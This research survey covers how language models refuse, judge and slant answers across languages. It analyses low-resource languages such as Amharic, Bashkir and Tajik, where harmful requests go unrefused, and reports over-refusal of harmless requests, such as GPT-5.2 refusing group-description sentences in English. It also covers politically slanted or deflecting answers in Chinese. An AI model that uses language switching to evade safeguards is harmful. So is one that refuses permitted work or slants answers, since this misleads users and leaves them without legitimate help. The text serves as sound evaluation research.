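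The study doesn't report *d′* and *c*, but these rates are enough to calculate them. For the low-resource languages, *z*(*H*) is −0.15 and *z*(*F*) is −1.29, which gives a *d′* of about 1.14 and a *c* of about 0.72. For the high-resource languages, *d′* is about 3.47 and *c* about 0.57. Most of the change is therefore in discriminability. If the models had only become more reluctant to refuse, they would have refused about one in 7,000 harmless requests in the low-resource languages, instead of the observed one in ten.

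The averages conceal large differences between models and languages:

| Model | Language | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | English | 89.5% | 0.4% | 3.91 | 0.70 |
| | Swahili | 22.9% | 9.0% | 0.60 | 1.04 |
| | Amharic | 4.4% | 5.4% | −0.10 | 1.66 |
| | Yoruba | 43.5% | 39.8% | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-2-9B | English | 97.9% | 2.0% | 4.09 | 0.01 |
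| | Swahili | 86.2% | 1.0% | 3.42 | 0.62 |
| | Amharic | 72.7% | 14.4% | 1.67 | 0.23 |
| | Yoruba | 66.6% | 30.4% | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | English | 92.7% | 0.4% | 4.11 | 0.60 |
| | Korean | 50.5% | 0.0% | 3.10 | 1.54 |
| | Swahili | 38.6% | 0.8% | 2.12 | 1.35 |
| | Amharic | 9.8% | 7.0% | 0.18 | 1.38 |

(A rate of exactly 0% has no *z* value, so the Korean row uses the correction that Gupta and Tanwisuth apply, which adds half a refusal to the count and one to the number of requests.)

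Qwen refused harmless requests in Yoruba almost as often as harmful ones, so its refusals had little to do with harm, even though Yoruba looks like its safest low-resource language when only harmful requests are counted. Gemma's criterion for refusing was nearly the same in Yoruba as in English, but it was much worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in Yoruba. Llama in Korean comes closest to a case where only the criterion changed, making refusals less likely.

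But the Korean result depends heavily on which model labels the answers. Aziz and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, which labelled 50.5% of Llama's answers to harmful Korean requests as refusals. When they repeated the labelling with two specialised safety models, the figures were 57.5% and 95.6%. At 95.6%, *d′* would be about 4.0 and *c* about 0.3, and there would be no reluctance to refuse that needed explaining.

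GPT-4o-mini was also instructed to count garbled and irrelevant answers as non-refusals, so some non-refusals may be realization failures rather than harmful help.

### Scoring harm inside the model

As a model reads a request, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Aziz and colleagues took the average point for harmful requests in ten high-resource languages and the average point for harmless ones. Any new request can then be scored by how far its activations lie along the direction from the harmless average to the harmful one. Changing the activations along this direction also changed how often the models refused, so the link between the direction and refusal is more than a correlation.

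The AUC shows whether the scores still worked in other languages. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages, and even the worst low-resource results were far above chance.

Harmful requests scored lower on average in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, so fewer of them reached the range in which the models refuse. If the scores of harmless requests fall equally far, the scores still separate the two groups, but the same cut-off misses more of the harmful requests. Resetting the cut-off with one or two harmful and harmless examples from the new language often made the scores much better at classifying requests. This supports the view that the models detect the harm but fail to act on it. However, the drop was clearest for harmful requests.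 If the scores of harmless requests fell less, the two groups also became harder to separate.

The formula AUC = Φ(*d′*/√2), where Φ is the inverse of *z*, converts an AUC into a *d′*. An AUC of 0.85 corresponds to a *d′* of about 1.47, which is higher than the 1.14 calculated from the refusals, as one would expect if the models had information about harm that they didn't use.

But the difference is too small to support that conclusion. In a check of 600 answers in low-resource languages, people considered 473 to be non-refusals, and GPT-4o-mini labelled 32 of those as refusals. It also missed 13 of the 127 real refusals. If it made these errors equally often on harmful and harmless requests, the true refusal rates would be about 45% and 4%, and *d′* would be about 1.7. The models' refusals would then separate harmful from harmless requests slightly better than an AUC of 0.85 implies.

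The same drop in refusals can have different causes in different models. Qwen refused almost no harmful requests in Amharic. Aziz and colleagues trained a classifier on Qwen's activations and set its cut-off using 32 harmful and 32 harmless Amharic examples. The classifier labelled 83.6% of the harmful Amharic requests as harmful. When the researchers strengthened the harm signal for those requests, Qwen still didn't refuse most of them. Across low-resource languages, the classifier had correctly labelled 67.8% of the harmful requests that Qwen didn't refuse after this treatment. For Gemma, the figure was only 6.3%, so the classifier had missed nearly all of the requests that Gemma still didn't refuse.

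### Is the separation weaker after all?

A year earlier, in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had blamed missed refusals on weak separation between harmful and harmless requests. They studied the same three models in 14 languages, using a set of requests that Aziz and colleagues later extended. They found that the direction associated with refusal was roughly the same in each language, but that harmful and harmless requests formed less distinct clusters outside English. The harmful requests that the models did not refuse lay between the two clusters, which also fits the lower scores that Aziz and colleagues found.

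They measured how distinct the clusters were with a silhouette score, which compares each point's distance from its own cluster with its distance from the other one. The score runs from −1 to 1, and higher means more distinct. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the analysis with a larger Qwen model and added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The table shows selected results from both studies.

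| Model | Language | Harmful requests not refused | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | English | 1.9% | 0.50 |
| | German | 3.5% | 0.22 |
| | Chinese | 11.9% | 0.23 |
| | Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | English | 4.9% | 0.36 |
| | Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.17 |
| | Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.09 |
| | Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.05 |
| | Tajik | 92.0% | 0.07 |

The Llama results don't fit the explanation well. The clusters are more distinct in Yoruba than in German, although Llama refused nearly all harmful requests in German and few in Yoruba. The smaller Qwen model shows the same reversal. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Yoruba points are tightly packed, which raises the silhouette score even when the clusters are close together. The score also reflects every difference between requests, including topic and style, so two groups can have a low score and still be easy to tell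 apart along one direction. The low scores that Wang and colleagues report therefore don't contradict the high AUCs that Aziz and colleagues found.

Ivanova's results fit much better, since the clusters are least distinct in the two languages with the fewest refusals. But she measured the clusters only at layer 30, chosen because it worked well for English. When she compared all the layers, the Bashkir signal was most like the English one at layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik signal at layers 20 to 25. Some of the apparent weakness may therefore come from measuring at the wrong layer.

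Ivanova also relied on machine translation. She checked the translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, but had no native speakers to review them, and she was least confident about Bashkir. The rates in the table include any answer that isn't a refusal. In Belarusian, 24.7% of answers weren't refusals, but only about 16% counted as successful attacks. Because Ivanova doesn't report refusals of harmless requests, we can't calculate *d′* for Tajik or Bashkir.

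### Harm or alarming words?

A high AUC shows that the activations differ between harmful and harmless requests, but not that the model understood the harm. Aziz and colleagues used ordinary instructions as the harmless requests and requests about crimes and weapons as the harmful ones, so a model that could recognize only the Swahili words for "bomb" and "steal" could tell most of them apart.

The models may have understood little of the requests in Swahili and Amharic. On a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, where guessing would give about 25%, Qwen scored 26.9% in Swahili and 26.2% in Amharic. Gemma scored only 28.9% in Swahili, yet it refused 86.2% of harmful Swahili requests and just 1.0% of harmless ones. Academic questions are harder to understand than most requests, so these scores don't prove that the models misread the requests. But the study had no comprehension probe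 to show whether they understood them.

*False Sense of Security* (2025) had already found this weakness in English. It tested classifiers trained on models' activations by giving them harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to "kill" a Python process (a running program). The classifiers wrongly flagged between 40% and 80% of these questions as harmful.

In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) responded to Aziz and colleagues by running a similar test across languages. They trained a classifier on a model's activations for English requests and applied it to translations. In the easy condition, the harmless requests were ordinary instructions. In the hard condition, they came from XSTest, which contains harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, along with harmful counterparts. The table gives the AUC for two models.

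| Language | Qwen2.5-7B, easy | Qwen2.5-7B, hard | Aya-Expanse-8B, easy | Aya-Expanse-8B, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

In Amharic, Qwen's result falls from the equivalent of a *d′* of 2.8 to about 0.2. Qwen refused harmful and harmless Amharic requests about equally often, even though something in its activations separates obviously harmful requests from ordinary ones. But that signal, whatever it is, is nearly useless for telling a dangerous request from a harmless one that sounds dangerous, so it would be misleading to say that Qwen recognised the harm in Amharic and chose to help.

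Bad translation could produce the same pattern, and hard requests are especially easy to mistranslate. A translator who takes "kill a Python process" literally may produce a question about killing a snake. Balani and Panda checked for this by translating the requests back into English and measuring how much the wording overlapped with the original. The overlap was almost the same for Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese, but the AUC for Qwen fell by 0.208 in Telugu and by only 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. So translation quality, by this measure, doesn't explain the difference. However, the same small model translated in both directions, so the check may have missed some of its errors.

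Another possible cause is the way models split text into tokens. Qwen uses about eight tokens in Telugu for each English word, but only about one in Chinese. Balani and Panda had only nine languages besides English, too few to separate this effect from the effect of the amount of training text. Hindi also needs many tokens, but its accuracy fell much less.

Their classifier was trained only on English and, like Ivanova's measurements, used a layer chosen for English. A low score in Amharic therefore doesn't prove that Qwen has no information about harm in that language. The information could be at another layer or in another form. The harmful requests, as well as the harmless ones, differed between the easy and hard conditions. But the English score stayed near 1 in both conditions, so the hard requests must be harder mainly in the weaker languages.

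A *d′* calculated from refusals also depends on which harmless requests are used. In English, Llama-3.1-8B has a *d′* of 4.11 with the requests used by Aziz and colleagues, but 1.79 in the study by Gupta and Tanwisuth, who took their harmless requests from XSTest. Different instructions and a different judge may account for part of the gap. Harmless requests that are too easy to recognise as harmless may therefore hide a real difference in understanding between languages.

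### Information that a model has but doesn't use

Even a signal that captures harm may not influence the answer. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found clear examples of this in two tasks that don't involve safety. In one, six models had to label negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", as true or false. Classifiers trained on the activations could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model. Yet several models answered badly before the training that turns a raw model into an assistant and well afterwards, so they had the information before they learned to use it.

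The other judgement was whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Classifiers trained on the activations did well, but the models' answers were poor and often ranked the texts in the wrong order, rating human texts as more likely to be AI-written. A higher or lower threshold can't cause that, because it doesn't change the order of the texts. The models must have been using the wrong cues or the right ones backwards. But classifiers that only counted words and word pairs also did well, so the activations may partly have contained simple information about vocabulary.

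Both cases show that a model can have usable information about a text and still give an answer that ignores it, so a model that fails to refuse may have detected the harm without acting on it. To show that this happens with harmful requests in Swahili, researchers would need hard harmless requests written by Swahili speakers and a comprehension probe for each request. If the model could explain what the user wanted, and its activations separated harmful requests from the hard harmless ones, it would be much more likely that the model had failed to act on the harm.

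### Unnecessary refusals that disappear in Swahili

A model can also refuse less in another language because it refuses too much in English. Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to complete 4,900 sentences in English and in Swahili, such as "A [group] is known for...". The sentences mentioned groups defined by race, religion, age and other traits, and none was a request for anything harmful. GPT-5.2 refused 169 in English and none in Swahili. Gemini refused none in either language.

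Of the 169 refusals, 104 involved race or ethnicity. The paper gives a refusal rate of 17.8% for "Black person", but this looks like a share of all the refusals, since 17.8% of 169 is 30, while 17.8% of the 50 sentences about each group is not a whole number. If so, GPT-5.2 refused 30 of the 50 sentences about a Black person in English and completed all 50 in Swahili.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that particular English words triggered the refusals, whatever the sentence meant. This would be the same kind of mistake as flagging a question about killing a Python process. Their claim that the result is independent of translation quality seems too strong. Native speakers found many errors in the machine-translated Swahili, including an invented word for "Sikh", and a wrong group name might not trigger a refusal. Mistranslation is a less likely explanation for a common phrase like "Black person".

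A general reluctance to refuse in Swahili would also explain the result. GPT-5.2 refused 3.4% of these harmless sentences in English and, allowing for chance, probably fewer than 0.1% in Swahili. If general reluctance caused that drop, the model would also refuse fewer harmful requests in Swahili. Under signal detection theory, a model that refused 95% of them in English would refuse fewer than about 60% in Swahili. If the model was instead reacting to a few English words about race, its refusals of requests for help with fraud or weapons might not change. The study included no harmful requests, so it can't show which explanation is right.

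## Do models judge moral questions differently across languages once wording and comprehension are checked?

Few studies of moral judgement check both the wording of their questions and the model's understanding of them. Most translate a set of questions and compare the answers. Others use dilemmas that native speakers have judged in their own language, or keep the dilemma fixed and change only the language the model reasons in. Research on political questions adds evidence from Chinese, a language in which leading models perform well.

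### Translated dilemmas and one-line questions

The broadest comparison is *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2025), by Zhijing Jin and colleagues. They gave models trolley problems, in which some people will die and the model must choose whom to spare, in more than 100 languages, and found that the models' preferences shifted between languages. They also reworded the prompts to test how stable the answers were, but a study that large can hardly test whether each model understood each dilemma in each language. Models of that period read many of these languages poorly, and a model that mixes up the two groups of people will seem to have strange views about whom to save. The study is therefore only weak evidence about why answers vary with language, though it is good evidence that they do.

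An informal test in 2026 used four stronger models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model scored topics from 0 to 100 for how important and positive they are for society, 20 times per topic in each of four languages. In Arabic, the models generally gave lower scores to homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion, and higher scores to Islam, Christianity and religion in general. Their scores for democracy, free speech and gender equality varied less. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 scored homosexuality relatively high in Chinese.

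Models this capable are unlikely to misread a one-line question in Arabic, but the choice of words could easily affect their scores. Arabic has a neutral term for homosexuality, *mithliyya*, and a hostile one, *shudhudh*, which means deviance. Using the second would probably lower the score whatever the model's values were. Twenty samples of one wording measure how much the score varies by chance, but not how much it would vary with a different translation. A second translator and a paraphrase baseline would have been more useful than additional samples.

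Sonnet 4.6 scored almost everything between about 60 and 70, except in Hindi, where it refused all 20 times. These refusals probably have a single cause, such as one phrase in the Hindi prompt, so they are closer to one observation than to 20. Scores varied more between languages for the two larger models (average standard deviations of 6.0 and 6.9) than for the two smaller ones (4.2 each). Poor comprehension would usually produce more variation in the smaller models, but the difference between the larger and smaller models wasn't statistically significant. The test's author also warns that the translations may not preserve meaning perfectly and that the results don't prove that a model has a coherent set of values for each language.

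### Do models become more Chinese in Chinese?

In *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, Lu, Song and Zhang (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT and Baidu's ERNIE tests from cultural psychology in English and Chinese. In Chinese, the models' answers were more interdependent, giving more weight to groups and relationships. They were also more holistic, for example explaining people's behaviour more by their situation than by their character. In English, the answers were more independent and analytic. Psychologists have reported similar differences between Chinese and American people.

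Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, object that the study used only two models and 4 to 12 items per task. Lu and colleagues also didn't release their items or prompts, so other researchers couldn't check the wording. Sun and Wang therefore wrote new items based on the same psychological scales, 30 to 60 for each of four experiments, and gave them to eight models. None of the experiments showed an overall effect of language. Two versions of the prompt gave similar results, which is some reassurance that the findings don't depend on wording.

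However, their results don't rule out an effect of language. Of the 32 comparisons between English and Chinese (eight models in four experiments), seven were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce one or two. The affected models changed from task to task: DeepSeek and Qwen in the first experiment, ERNIE, GPT and Qwen in the second, and Kimi and GPT in the fourth. This is evidence against a tendency shared by all models, but it is consistent with smaller effects that depend on the model and the task.

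One of the four experiments also told the models to answer as an "average Chinese person" in both languages. If a Chinese prompt changes answers partly by suggesting a Chinese speaker, this instruction would remove some of the difference the experiment was meant to find. The items were also new, so the two studies could disagree because their questions differed. Neither study used a comprehension probe, although this matters less for leading models in English and Chinese than it would for small models in Hindi.

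*Nature Human Behaviour*, which published the original study, declined to publish the critique. According to Sun and Wang, the journal said the critique didn't clarify the study further or challenge its conclusions enough. Lu and colleagues don't appear to have responded in print.

### Comparing models with native speakers

If models took on the values of a language's speakers, their judgements in that language should resemble the speakers' own. Farid and colleagues tested this with the native dilemmas in UniMoral, where the models matched English speakers best and Hindi speakers worst. They also used three translated test sets, two with verdicts from English speakers and one, CMoralEval, with verdicts from Chinese speakers.

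On the two sets with English speakers' verdicts, the models scored highest in English. On CMoralEval, where the verdicts were given in Chinese, they scored highest in Russian, with an F1 of 0.51, and slightly higher in English than in Chinese. The language of the verdicts therefore does not seem to be the only reason the models scored highest in English on the first two sets. It seems unlikely that using Russian brings models' moral judgements closer to Chinese people's than using Chinese does. The scores in these three languages were close, so small differences in translation or competence may have decided the order.

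UniMoral also records the moral values of the people who judged its dilemmas, such as how much they care about fairness or authority. Farid and colleagues tested whether these values predicted the models' choices. None did in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi. Concern for fairness was negatively associated with the models' choices in English and positively associated with them in Spanish. Concern for preventing harm, which psychologists often treat as widely shared, didn't predict the choices in any language.

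Misreading could hide such associations, because random mistakes weaken any link between a person's values and a model's choices. That explanation is plausible in Hindi, where the models did badly, but less plausible in English, where they did best and still showed no association with preventing harm.

The native dilemmas avoid translation, but Farid and colleagues did not test whether the models understood each one. Their results count against the idea that switching language gives a model the values of that language's speakers, but don't show how much of the remaining variation comes from poor competence. The largest of their 13 models had 70 billion parameters, so leading models may behave differently.

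### Changing the reasoning and leaving the story alone

Li and colleagues came closer to ruling out misreading by separating the input language from the reasoning language. They had models judge whether the narrator of each story had acted wrongly. They used 847 stories from a Reddit forum where people ask that question about their own conflicts, and 1,048 adapted from CMoralEval.

Nine models judged every story in four conditions, with the story in English or Chinese and the reasoning in English or Chinese. The researchers set the reasoning language with an instruction such as "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese". Four other models judged the stories only in the two conditions where the story and reasoning languages matched. Two of these, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, didn't follow instructions to reason in Chinese, and the other two didn't produce separate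 reasoning.

Let *Y*(*s*, *r*) be the percentage of narrators a model condemns when the story is in language *s* and the reasoning in language *r*, with E for English and C for Chinese. The effects of the two languages are then

Δ(input) = ½ × ( |*Y*(C, E) − *Y*(E, E)| + |*Y*(C, C) − *Y*(E, C)| )

Δ(reasoning) = ½ × ( |*Y*(E, C) − *Y*(E, E)| + |*Y*(C, C) − *Y*(C, E)| )

Each formula changes one language, holds the other fixed, and averages the sizes of the two resulting shifts. The table gives the published rates for four models on the Reddit stories and the effects calculated from them.

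| Model | English story, English reasoning | English story, Chinese reasoning | Chinese story, English reasoning | Chinese story, Chinese reasoning | Δ(input) | Δ(reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie 4.5 | 54.9% | 33.7% | 57.4% | 30.9% | 2.7 | 23.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.4% | 30.3% | 37.5% | 31.3% | 3.5 | 9.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42.7% | 40.0% | 43.4% | 44.8% | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Grok-4 | 34.4% | 53.6% | 48.4% | 28.8% | 19.4 | 19.4 |

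Li and colleagues report that, across the nine models, changing the reasoning language produced an average shift of 7.2 points on the Reddit stories and 6.9 points on the Chinese stories. Changing the input language produced average shifts of 3.5 and 3.3 points. Models were usually more lenient when they reasoned in Chinese. Because the formulas ignore the direction of each shift, random variation adds to the averages instead of cancelling out, so Claude's small effects may be little more than chance.

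The published rates don't reproduce these averages. Applying the formulas to all nine models gives 11.3 points for reasoning language and 7.2 for input language on the Reddit stories, and 6.2 and 2.0 on the Chinese ones. Grok's rates look especially doubtful. According to the table, Chinese reasoning raised its condemnation of narrators in the English stories by 19 points, but Li and colleagues report that changing the reasoning language altered only 12.0% of its verdicts, and the two figures can't both be right for the same stories. Reasoning language has the larger average effect either way, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

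Averaged over the nine models, changing only the input language altered 18.3% of individual verdicts on the Reddit stories and 16.1% on the Chinese ones. Changing only the reasoning language altered 17.8% and 13.1%. The input language therefore changed at least as many verdicts as the reasoning language, but its changes went in both directions and largely cancelled out. Scattered misreadings or ordinary sensitivity to wording would have that effect. Without a paraphrase baseline, we can't tell how many of those verdicts would have changed if someone had reworded the stories in English.

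### How good were the translations?

DeepSeek-R1 translated the Reddit stories into Chinese, and Qwen3-235B translated the Chinese stories into English. Two bilingual researchers read a random sample and judged that the translations preserved meaning and moral framing. Five models also rated how prominent different moral concerns were in each story, and their ratings of the original and translated versions correlated at 0.89 for the Reddit stories and 0.83 for the Chinese ones. The average embedding similarity was lower, at 0.71 and 0.79 respectively, partly because the translation models were allowed to adapt details, such as changing YouTube to Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media app.

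Some adaptations went further. In one English story, a sister-in-law lives with her mother, who pays many of her bills. In the Chinese version, she is around sixty and still "lies flat" (slang for refusing to strive) at her mother's home. This makes her look worse, which could change the verdict on the narrator who complains about her.

Li and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on the Reddit stories with Google Translate. Among the eight models that completed all four conditions, the average effect was 7.8 points for reasoning language and 3.4 for input language, close to the original result. Much of the gap between the two comes from Ernie, which had a reasoning-language effect of 27.9 points. Without Ernie, the averages would be 4.9 and 2.9.

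The new translations made more difference to the simpler comparison between all-English and all-Chinese conditions. The rate at which models condemned narrators was 5.6 points lower in Chinese with the original translations, and 2.6 points lower with Google's. This change could be due to chance (p = 0.19), but a study that uses only one translator might report an effect twice as large as it would have found with another.

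### What Chinese reasoning could change besides values

Misreading the story is an unlikely explanation for the effect of reasoning language, because the model reads the same text in both conditions. If it misunderstands an English sentence, it should usually do so whether it then reasons in English or in Chinese. A detail could still get lost when the model restates an English story in Chinese. Researchers could test for this by asking factual questions about the story under each reasoning instruction, but Li and colleagues did not.

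A model might also reason less well in Chinese. The Chinese reasoning was about a quarter as long as the English, counted in characters, and Li and colleagues suggest that less deliberation could make verdicts more lenient. But Chinese needs far fewer characters than English to say the same thing, so this comparison greatly exaggerates the difference. A better test would match the reasoning by content, or check whether models also make more mistakes when they reason in Chinese about stories with an obvious answer.

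The instruction is a more serious problem, because it tells the model to be a native Chinese speaker as well as to use Chinese. Ernie's results suggest that this matters. Given the CMoralEval stories in Chinese, Ernie never reasoned in English when told to, yet it condemned 43.6% of the narrators under that instruction and 31.5% when told to reason in Chinese, so the language of its reasoning can't explain the difference. Ernie may have adopted the role of an English speaker, or the language of its final answer may have mattered. In the six models that followed the instruction more than 90% of the time, the average effects were closer together, at 5.2 points for reasoning language and 3.5 for input language.

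Li and colleagues tried to separate the effect of taking on the role of a Chinese speaker from the effect of the language by telling three models to answer in Chinese but keep the moral standards they would use in English. Compared with the original Chinese instruction, this lowered the share of verdicts that differed from the English ones, from 50.0% to 36.7% for Ernie, from 28.6% to 25.0% for Qwen and from 11.5% to 7.7% for Claude. But the test had only 30 stories, and the drops for Qwen and Claude were one verdict each. A more direct test would also give a model the role of a Chinese speaker while letting it reason in English.

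A model may also assume a different setting in each language. In one story, a couple ask the wife's sister and brother-in-law, who are staying with them, to stop showering together. In the all-English condition, a model condemned the hosts for imposing a needless rule on guests under great stress. In the all-Chinese condition, it sided with the hosts, partly because shared bathing can be awkward in Chinese families. Li and colleagues picked this example because the verdict changed, so it isn't typical. But if the model assumed in the Chinese condition that the family was Chinese, it may have applied the same principle in both conditions, such as respect for the customs of the house, to different facts.

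The models' overall leniency changed more across language conditions than their ranking of moral concerns. Li and colleagues estimated how strongly concerns such as harm, loyalty and authority predicted each model's verdicts, then ranked them. The rankings were similar across conditions, with an average correlation of 0.88. This looks more like a higher threshold of evidence for condemning someone than a change in how the models weigh moral concerns.

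Li and colleagues compared 13,017 pairs of answers that differed only in the instructed reasoning language, and the verdict changed in 19.3% of them. Among the quarter of pairs with the most similar reasoning, it still changed in 14.5%. It changed in only 2.9% when the final explanations were also very similar, which is unsurprising because the explanations justify the verdicts, and opposite verdicts need different justifications. The experiment is good evidence that an instruction to reason in Chinese can change a moral verdict even when the wording of the story stays the same. It does not show how the model reached its verdicts internally, or whether the language or the role had the larger effect.

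### Political refusals in Chinese

Models can also refuse political questions more often in one language than another. Low competence is an unlikely reason when a Chinese company's model refuses in Chinese, but studies that cover more languages are harder to interpret. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) compares refusals about political figures and reports that Claude and GPT refused most often in Chinese, while Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek refused most often in Arabic. Some of the answers counted as refusals only state that the model has no information about the person, which could reflect caution or a gap in the model's knowledge.

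In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The models from outside China refused at most 2.8% of the time. Refusals were generally more common in Chinese than in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between models from China and the others.

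The set included 30 less sensitive questions, and Chinese models refused these much less often. This is a useful check on competence because a model with poor Chinese should have had trouble with them too. Lack of knowledge is harder to rule out. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. This answer may have been an evasion, or censorship may have left too little about Liu in the model's Chinese training text.

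Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, used something close to a comprehension probe. They asked models for help with lawful, peaceful political activities, such as organising a petition, and changed only the city names and the word for the government. In English, four Chinese models refused 86.1% of requests set in China, 24.0% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in invented places. The models also refused requests that involved organising people more often than requests that only expressed an opinion, even when the requests supported the government.

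The researchers then showed the models the same requests in Chinese and asked them to classify how far each one involved organising people. Three of the four models did so without refusing, and they correctly recognised 95.2% of the requests that criticised the government without organising anyone. In English, the four models had refused 42% of such requests. The models understood the distinction in Chinese, so a failure to understand it probably isn't why they refused mere criticism. The probe doesn't test everything that might matter in a request, but none of the moral studies above includes a comparable check on its own items.

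When Liu and colleagues repeated the main experiment in Chinese, organising people raised the refusal rate by 29 points, almost the same as the 27 points in English. The gap between requests about China and requests about a foreign country was about 20 points in Chinese, down from 62 in English. However, the models deflected 23% of the political requests in Chinese, for example by sending the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. The smaller gap therefore may not mean that the models were less protective of the Chinese government in Chinese.

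The models had no difficulty with Chinese, so poor language competence doesn't explain their deflections. Counting only explicit refusals would therefore underestimate their caution in Chinese. Including deflections widened the gap between requests about China and those about other countries, but the gap was still smaller in Chinese than in English. The comparison between languages is provisional, because only two AI reviewers have coded the Chinese answers.

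Counting explicit refusals can miss a restriction entirely. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, found that refusals of politically sensitive questions fell from 25% to 0% across three generations of one model family, while a score for how closely the answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's account rose to its maximum. A single judge model gave these scores, so they are more useful for comparing models than as exact measurements.

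### Answers that favour one side

A model can answer every question and still take a different position in each language. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) asked four models in English and Chinese to write about 60 political issues, half concerning China and half the United States. The models were asked for texts such as a report outline. Lim and Röttger translated the request templates by hand and checked their judge model against human judgments on 250 answers in each language. The judge did about equally well in both (F1 of 0.81 in English and 0.80 in Chinese), so poor scoring in Chinese is unlikely to have caused the differences.

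The table combines the mostly and entirely favourable answers, and likewise the unfavourable ones. Each cell gives the percentage in English, then in Chinese.

| Model | China: favourable | China: unfavourable | US: favourable | US: unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.2 → 31.3 | 33.4 → 17.9 | 22.1 → 27.1 | 10.5 → 8.1 |
| Llama 3.3 | 11.9 → 22.0 | 39.7 → 32.6 | 20.9 → 24.3 | 17.8 → 16.3 |
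| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.1 → 38.0 | 34.1 → 14.8 | 13.7 → 16.6 | 19.2 → 30.2 |
| Qwen-3 | 12.8 → 39.0 | 27.1 → 10.8 | 13.2 → 14.3 | 19.0 → 30.4 |

All four models were more favourable towards China in Chinese. A general tendency to write more positively in Chinese could explain part of this for GPT-4o-mini and Llama, which also became slightly more favourable towards the United States, but it can't explain the results for DeepSeek and Qwen, which became much more critical of the United States. Weak comprehension is also an unlikely cause, since it wouldn't normally make a model more favourable towards one country and more critical of another.

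Wording may still account for some of the effect. Two of the issues with the largest differences for GPT-4o-mini and Llama were "Chinese foreign influence campaigns" and "Xi Jinping's approach to governance". In English, an "influence campaign" usually suggests covert manipulation, but the literal Chinese translation lacks that connotation. The Chinese phrase for Xi's approach is closer to "Xi Jinping's way of governing the country", which sounds more respectful. Testing a second translation of such phrases would show how much the wording contributed.

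Training data is another possible cause. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and English. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that the Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 88.2% of comparisons for Claude Opus, 84% for GPT-4o, 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 68.8% for Claude Sonnet. If language made no difference, the figures should be close to 50%.

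Waight and colleagues also showed that training text can produce this kind of shift. They chose Llama 2 13B because its training data contained little or no Chinese state media, then trained it further on 6,400 news items scripted by the Chinese state. The retrained model gave a more favourable answer than the original nearly 80% of the time. They couldn't repeat the experiment on commercial models, so it shows a possible cause of those models' behaviour but doesn't prove that this is the actual cause.

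The languages of the question and the answer may each contribute, as input and reasoning language did in the moral dilemmas. According to Lantern's summary of a 2025 study by Ahmed, asking in English for an answer in Chinese reduced the signs of censorship compared with asking in Chinese, but didn't remove them.

The pattern extends beyond China. In a second comparison by Waight and colleagues, with 6,051 prompts about 37 countries, models tended to describe a government more favourably in the local language than in English if the country had less press freedom. Good Authority, a political science website, reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries. Competence may be a confound here too. Some countries with little press freedom also have languages with little text online, and a model might fall back on bland, polite descriptions in those languages. Researchers could check this by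 asking about the country's food or sport too, and seeing whether those answers also become more favourable in the local language.

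## Did language cause the reported East-West differences in intuitions about names?

Philosophers have argued about the same confound in people. A 2004 experiment found that students in Hong Kong and the United States judged a story about a name differently, but both groups had read the story in English. Other researchers have since repeated the experiment in Chinese, Japanese and several other languages, so we can see how much of the difference remains when people answer in their own language.

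### Whom is John talking about?

The story comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Most people who have heard of the mathematician Kurt Gödel know only that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose that a man called Schmidt actually proved it, and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript after Schmidt's death and took the credit. When John, who has heard only the usual account, uses the name "Gödel", whom is he talking about?

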